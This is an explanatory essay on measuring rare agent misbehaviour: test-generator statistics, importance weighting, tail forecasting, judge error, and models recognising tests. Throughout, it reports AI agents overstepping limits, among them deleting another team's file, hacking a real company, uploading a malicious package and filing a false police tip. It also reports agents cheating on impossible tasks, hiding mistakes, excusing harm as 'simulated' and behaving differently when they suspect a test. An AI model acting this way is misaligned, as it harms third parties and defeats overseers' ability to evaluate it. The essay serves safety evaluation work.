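
In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

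The scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent episodes. Finding no cheating in 140 independent episodes would put the rate of cheating below about 2%, which is far too high a limit to rule out a failure that occurs once in 2,000 tasks.

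Counting scenarios gives an even weaker limit. If a model never cheated in any of the 25, up to 11% of similar scenarios could still make it cheat. That limit assumes the 25 are a random sample of a larger set, but Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests. The average also counts every scenario equally, regardless of how common it is in real use. This makes the scores much better for comparing models than for estimating how often an agent will cheat at work.

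### Conditions that have to coincide

A failure can be rare because it needs several ordinary conditions at once. Suppose the office agent hides a mistake only when the log is off, the deadline is short, a tool has failed and the client is important. If each condition is present in a tenth of environments, independently of the others, then all four occur together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 episodes.

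Testers need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of producing this combination at least once. If the agent then hides its mistake one time in 20, they need about 600,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it do so.

The easiest remedy is to make each condition more common. If each is present in half of the environments, the combination appears in 1 of 16.

Software testers also use *combinatorial designs*, small sets of tests that include every combination of a chosen number of settings. The four kinds of office task described earlier are an example, since they cover every pair of settings but not every combination of three. Twelve yes-or-no conditions allow 4,096 environments and 7,920 combinations of four settings. A design with 24 environments can include all 7,920 combinations.

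| How testers choose environments | Environments to include one given combination | Episodes to see the failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random, each condition in a tenth | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| At random, each condition in half | 47 | 960 |
| Design covering all combinations of four | 24 | 1,400 |

The random methods have a 95% chance of including the combination, while the design always includes it. The last column assumes that the agent fails one time in 20 when the conditions are right, and gives the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Under this assumption, the design needs 59 runs of each environment.

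Most of the improvement comes from making the conditions common. The design adds little beyond that when failure is still a matter of chance under those conditions, because 1,400 random environments would include each combination about 88 times on average. Random environments can also differ in everything else, while the design repeats the same 24 environments. A design is more useful when each environment is expensive to build or when the agent nearly always fails under the right conditions.

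*cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment that varied conditions together in this way. It gave four models a sorting task in 24 scenarios that combined different threats, difficulty levels and instructions not to cheat. When the task was impossible, agents often cheated to pass the tests, sometimes even when the instructions prohibited it. An experiment that varied only the instructions on an easy task could have missed this cheating.

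Guided search can do better than either method if each condition makes the agent behave slightly worse, because the search can then find the conditions one at a time. Otherwise, testers would need a search that rewards variety, such as quality-diversity search.

But a search doesn't show how common a failure is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that optimization can find behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behavior by searching in the wrong place. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because the episodes in the search are not a random sample.

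### From the generator's frequencies to real ones

When testers make a rare condition common, they also raise the failure rate they measure. *Importance weighting* converts it back to an estimate for real use:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × hᵢ

w(x) = frequency of x in real use / frequency of x in the generator

Here xᵢ is the situation in episode i, and hᵢ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't.

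Suppose testers plant a mistake that only the agent can see in half of 1,000 office tasks. In real use, such mistakes occur in 1 task in 100, so the testers weight each of these tasks by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If the agent conceals about 25 of the 500 mistakes, the estimated rate of concealment is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000 tasks, which matches the true rate. With 1,000 ordinary tasks, the testers would have had a 61% chance of seeing no concealment.

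The method also makes a clean result more informative. If the agent honestly reported all 500 planted mistakes, testers could be 95% confident that it conceals fewer than 0.6% of such mistakes. Multiplying by 0.01, the assumed frequency of these mistakes in real use, puts the rate of concealment below 0.006% of episodes. Showing this without planting mistakes would take 50,000 clean episodes. Both calculations assume that the planted mistakes are like real ones and that 1 in 100 is the right frequency.

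Researchers use the same idea to test self-driving cars in simulation. They make the other simulated drivers brake hard or cut in more often than real drivers do, then give the resulting crashes less weight to match real traffic. They can estimate how often real drivers do these things from recordings of real roads. Testers of office agents would need similar records of real office work.

Weighting cannot recover a situation that the generator never produces. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to a model's sampled responses and states that the sampling method must be able to produce every response the original model could. Test environments must meet an equivalent condition. In the original office generator, an office without a log has a frequency of zero, so its weight would require dividing by zero. In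 practice, no such office appears in the sum, so the estimate is too low without any warning.

A generator that makes environments for one agent at a time has a similar gap. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Single-agent episodes include no neighbors, so they could not reveal this difference however they were weighted.

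Situations that the generator rarely produces are also a problem. Suppose a kind of task makes up a tenth of real use but only 1 of 10,000 generated episodes. That one episode has a weight of 1,000, and the others have weights of about 0.9. The effective sample size, using the standard formula (Σw)² / Σw², is only about 99. The estimate depends almost entirely on what the agent did in one episode.

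### Forecasting from the worst cases

A test run with no failures doesn't show whether the agent came close to failing in some environments. Jones and colleagues use such near failures to predict what will happen at a much larger scale.

They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows a particular behavior. If a model refuses a request in 99 of 100 attempts, the elicitation probability is about 1%, and a test with a single attempt would probably record the request as safe. The method then has three steps:

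1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and pick the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. If we write p as 10⁻ᵏ, the line means that k shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

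| Number of queries | k for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested this with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 for each substance. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, instead of generating many full responses. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful response. The alternative method fitted a normal curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones.

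In the table, an average error of 1 means that a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7, some of the other forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve. The lower rate is better for safety because an underestimate is more dangerous than a false alarm.

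Another experiment is closer to agent testing. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often the misaligned answer would be the more likely one in a large set of instructions, using smaller test sets in which it never was. The average error was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for forecasts based on the normal curve. But a choice of answer is much easier to measure than an agent's actions over many steps, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not reflect open-ended behavior.

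The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they did not test what happens when the two distributions differ. They also note that a forecast based on only ten scores can depend on which queries happened to be in the test set, and that the set may be too small to show the true shape of the tail.

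For agents, testers would run each environment many times and extrapolate from the ten in which the agent misbehaved most often. With the original office generator, every estimate would be zero, so there would be nothing to extrapolate from. Adding offices without a log might not be enough if they were very rare. The ten worst environments could all be ones with a log where the agent committed some milder fault, and a line fitted to their scores could not be used to estimate concealment.

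### Estimating very low probabilities

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely response, but it complied with 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

To reduce the number of responses needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more readily. They sample responses from the altered model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

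They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful response more likely. The original wording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful response from the model Phi-4, but one rewording had a 19% chance. That was the highest of the 25, so it is not typical. Still, even superficial changes in wording can matter, so a clean result for one version of a scenario may not hold for another.

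The method needs access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first. For an agent, the weight of an episode would be the product of the weights of its responses, so over dozens of steps a few episodes could easily end up with nearly all the weight.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem, estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a particular word or word fragment when the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one to four layers and found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

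One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the output and then weights them. The other fits a statistical model to the network's internal activity and extrapolates, so it can give an estimate even if nobody has found such an input. The search methods were more accurate overall, but they depend on finding one.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models with a technique called multilevel splitting. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

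P(failure) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(failure, given the last step)

A one-in-10,000 event could consist of four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The program starts with many samples and keeps those closest to the rare output. It copies and varies these, then repeats the process until some produce the rare output. Parulekar and Liu apply this method to the network's internal activity instead of its inputs.

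The searches often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but it was less consistent and its estimates were sometimes much too low. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. A safety team might reasonably prefer to overestimate.

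Splitting would suit agent tests if testers could measure how close an episode came to failure. An agent that drafts a false report and then corrects it has come closer than one that never considers writing one. But if the agent's behavior looks normal until the moment it conceals a mistake, testers have no intermediate steps to measure.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the agent

When failures are rare, even a very accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of clean episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it flags one real failure and about 100 clean episodes, so about 99% of its flags are wrong.

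Using the share of flagged episodes as the failure rate would give 1.01% instead of 0.01%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate helps only if that rate is known very precisely. Even if it were known to be exactly 1%, distinguishing an agent with this failure from one that never fails would take nearly four million episodes.

Checking the flagged episodes is usually easier. People can review 100 of them for each real failure, or a second judge can check them first. If the second judge also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, about one false alarm remains per real failure. But two language models may well misread the same ambiguous report, so the improvement could be much smaller.

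Reviewing the flagged episodes doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed past benchmark runs for cheating, it had people confirm every case it reported, but it warns that its automated tool may have missed others.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes them, without relying on a judge's opinion. Planted errors in office tasks would serve the same purpose, but either check works only for misbehavior that the designers planned for.

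Testers can estimate how often a judge misses failures by giving it episodes that contain known failures. If it catches only 60 of 100, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean episodes rises from 3/n to about 5/n, so 30,000 clean episodes put the rate below 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The real limit could be higher if the agent hides its failures better than the testers hid the known ones.

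## Whether behavior in a generated environment carries over to deployment

Suppose the office generator now includes mistakes that only the agent can see, the testers run enough episodes, and the judge catches every false report. A clean result would still show only how the agent behaves in generated offices. A generated office may lack something that affects the agent's behavior in real ones. Even if it lacks nothing relevant, the agent may recognize that it is being tested and act differently.

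### Conditions that generated environments lack

Generated episodes are often much shorter than real work. In one incident that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company in a cybersecurity exercise that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. For about 1,800 actions it attacked only its intended target. Then it found a real company with a nearly identical name, and within another hundred actions it had downloaded user records and deleted an account. OpenART's long scenarios have a median of 97 tool calls, and a test of that length would have ended before the model did anything wrong.

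A long history can also make an agent less likely to follow its instructions. Anthropic replayed parts of another incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In the replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. In a 20-step office task, the instructions are always fairly recent, so this effect has little chance to appear.

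Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, groups of agents and runs of thousands of turns to its evaluations. Testers can easily add such conditions once an incident has revealed them, but the next missing condition may be as hard to guess as the manager's log was.

### How well models recognize tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked them whether each record came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this experiment with 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, including coding sessions that people had published. Each model answers up to five questions about a record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a working product. The record's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

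The researchers score each model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three company families scored highest in its family. Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

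These figures probably overstate how often a model thinks about being tested during ordinary work, because the researchers asked it directly. They could also understate how well a model can recognize a test, since it might not answer honestly. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. On two sets of work-like tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the interaction's purpose, but it did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. It could apparently tell that a task came from a benchmark and still see it as practical work.

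Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Neither method shows whether the difference affects how a model behaves.

### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether a model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief and watch its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes two results that point in different directions. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. This shows that recognizing a test can control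 behavior, but only in a model trained to work that way. Knecht and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that sometimes remark on being tested, and found that these remarks barely change how the models act.

Anthropic ran experiments on models not built for the purpose. The researchers took records of three of the incidents in the September assessment, edited the evidence at a chosen point, and let the model continue from there.

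| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%; still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Unreleased research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100% of replays, against 14% with a neutral opening |
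| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67% of replays, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted against it in 23% of replays, mostly by reading data |

Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, and its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 is more troubling for testers because its stated belief changed a lot while its actions stayed the same. Testers who read an agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test may therefore learn little about what drives its behavior. All these replays also begin partway through an attack, so some of the misbehavior may come from the model continuing what it had started.

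For Mythos 5 and the research model, the stated belief that nothing was real served as an excuse for doing harm. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort a test in either direction:

failure rate = b × (rate when the agent believes it is a test) + (1 − b) × (rate when it believes it is real)

Here b is the share of episodes in which the agent believes it is being tested. For two hypothetical agents, b is 90% in generated tests and 10% in real use.

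| | Agent that behaves for testers | Agent that is reckless in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rate when it believes it is a test | 0% | 40% |
| Rate when it believes it is real | 5% | 0% |
| Measured in generated tests | 0.5% | 36% |
| In real use | 4.5% | 4% |

The second agent looks 72 times worse than the first in tests, but the two are about equally bad in deployment. The second agent fails in deployment only when it mistakes deployment for a test.

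Such mistakes may be common. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues asked six models two questions to judge real coding sessions, and on average about half the answers were "test". The questions may have raised suspicion, so this isn't an estimate of b during ordinary work. Anthropic also suggests that, because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

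If an agent always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the episodes it doesn't recognize are evidence of how it will behave in deployment. If it recognizes 90% of 30,000 clean episodes, only 3,000 count, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If all the environments share an obvious sign that they are artificial, the clean episodes may provide no evidence.

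### Marks that come with mass production

A generator can repeat the same clues that a handwritten test might contain, such as signs that it is a test, across all 30,000 tests. The manager's and clients' messages and the files may all share the style of the language model that wrote them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own simulated tests, where a language model writes the messages attributed to humans and they can read that way.

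Clues too weak to notice in one email can add up across all the emails in a generated office. Suppose an email in this style is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a test as in real work, and the agent initially thinks real work is ten times as likely as a test. After 30 such emails, the odds of a test have risen by a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237, and the agent should be about 96% sure that it is in a test. This calculation treats the emails as independent evidence. The true figure would be lower because emails from one model share quirks, but longer and richer environments still give an agent more evidence about whether it is in a test.

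Variants of one scenario also share its plot, so a model can recognize them as tests even when the names and details change. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), in a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, describes a test suite of many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it had recognized the other cases too without saying so.

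### Building tests from real use

Testers can avoid some of these marks by starting from real records. Li and colleagues describe a technique from OpenAI researchers that takes a real conversation, removes the assistant's last response, and has the model under test write a new one. The user's request is therefore real, including its typos and odd context. If testers sample conversations at random, situations also appear at roughly their real frequencies, so the results need no importance weighting.

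Testing a model on a recorded interaction works well for a single response but less well for an agent, because the record no longer shows what happens after the agent's first new action. If the original assistant opened a spreadsheet and the new agent deletes it, someone has to invent the consequences. When Anthropic continued its edited incidents for several turns, another Claude model wrote the tool outputs, so part of the environment was again generated.

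The old assistant's writing also affects how real a session looks. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions that the same six had produced, with lower scores meaning more like real use. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 looked most real to every judge, averaging 0.41, while sessions with a Gemini model averaged 0.60. Although every session was real, the identity of the assistant explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to the last nine messages barely reduced this share, which stayed between 8.4% and 11.3%.

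Designers can also start from real code. In August 2026, the security firm Aikido recreated a gym's booking system after an agent had exploited a flaw in a real one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got around the simulated gym's booking limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of them it canceled another invented customer's reservation. So a simulation can reproduce real misbehavior when its designers know which flaw to include. With only ten runs, the true rate of getting around the limit could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and the experiment doesn't show how often agents encounter such flaws.

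### Filtering out the marks

If models can score how artificial a record looks, a developer can discard the worst environments or revise them until they pass. This is a serious reply to the worry about shared marks. Kissane and colleagues have already relied on such scores to show the benefit of real deployment materials. Without a score, a developer would have to guess whether a new style of email was an improvement.

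But the filter removes only what its judge detects. Li and colleagues found that newer models are better at recognizing tests, so a suite that last year's model took for real use may be recognized as a test by this year's. Testers also have to check a suite with more than one question, because GPT-5.4 answered questions about purpose and origin so differently. Li and colleagues correct statistically for the effect of the assistant's writing style, which makes their measurements fairer but doesn't make the tests harder to recognize.

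A filter can also discard the environments that testers need most. Suppose half of 30,000 offices contain a mistake that only the agent can see. The filter keeps only 5% of these offices, because the mistake looks staged, and 20% of the others. That leaves 750 offices with a mistake and 3,000 without, so the share with a mistake falls from a half to a fifth. Testers can correct for this if they recorded which offices had mistakes, but not for an unknown trigger that the filter removed entirely. Such triggers may include emergencies and bizarre requests, which can look fake even when they are real.

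It is therefore safest to report the realism score with the result and keep the rejected environments for separate analysis. If the agent conceals mistakes more often in offices that look real, testers should suspect that it behaves better when it recognizes a test. They would still need an experiment that changes only the agent's belief about whether it is being tested, because realistic offices may differ from artificial ones in other ways.

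### What happened on real websites

Tests on the live internet need no simulated websites. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models on the live internet had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

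The best-known case occurred in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the culprit's description, although the site gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip ended up in the site's spam.

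This test was itself a generator, in which real webpages supplied the variety and the agent wrote the tasks. It reached a situation few designers would have listed, a murder investigation. A simulated web built from common sites, such as shops and airlines, would probably not have included one.

Misbehavior of this general kind had already appeared in simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sometimes guessed passwords, bypassed logins and sent fabricated personal information through application forms during training on simulated websites and programs. Some of these tasks had no available solution. In about 1 in 4,000 training episodes (0.025%), the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on fake sites by calling them simulated. A suite of 1,000 independent episodes would have a 78% chance of missing behavior that rare. These episodes came from training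 a different model, so they were evidence of a general risk of fabricated form entries but could not be used to predict what Haiku 4.5 would do on a police website.

Live access also doesn't show whether the agent believes its actions are real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed live access when it tested seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how much it believed in a fictional scenario. A live test also differs from deployment, since few customers ask an agent to make up tasks on random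 pages.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and AISI no longer allows live access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Both decisions are reasonable, because the police and website owners never agreed to take part. But they remove one of the few direct checks on simulated results and make the remaining tests depend more on what designers put into them. Testers could save copies of randomly chosen webpages and disconnect the forms so that they send nothing. This would preserve much of the variety, including the murder page, though testers would have to simulate each site's response to a submission. To check the results, they would need records from ordinary use, where agents still visit live websites.

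### Misbehavior that might stay in the simulation

A contrived environment can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in deployment. Anthropic built a simulated version of the summer's cybersecurity incidents and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In AISI's live test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs. The tasks and definitions of harm differ, so the gap can't be used to convert simulated rates into live ones. One reason to expect a higher rate in the simulation is that its automated auditor tries to bring out misbehavior. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permission, arise in real use.

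The newer models took these actions only when they said the environment was fake, and they were right. But Mythos 5 has also mistaken the real internet for a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. The 31% and 33% would imply little danger if these models never made that mistake, but one has, so testers can't dismiss misbehavior just because the agent called the environment a simulation.

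People also disagree about whether behavior carries over to deployment from simulated societies, in which many agents live together for long periods. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported on Emergence World, a platform from the AI company Emergence that has over 40 virtual environments and uses real news and weather. Its makers say that ordinary tests, which use short, separate tasks, are more like exams than observations of real life. They say the agents committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities and habits.

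Opus 4.7's first 1,800 actions were harmless, which supports the makers' point about time. But a society in which agents struggle to survive differs from an office in many ways besides the length of the run. Crime may be one of the more useful options there, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may treat crime as a move in a game. The victims are simulated even though the weather reports are real. The crimes are good evidence that these agents can act this way under those rules, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave while handling invoices for six months.

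Testers could check whether the length of the run or the struggle for survival led to the crimes by changing one at a time. They could run the same agents for just as long in a simulated company with no struggle for survival, then restore the struggle but shorten the run. If the agents still commit crimes in the long company run, the result should concern anyone who deploys agents for months. If they commit crimes only when they must compete to survive, testers would then need to find out how often real work puts agents under comparable pressure.
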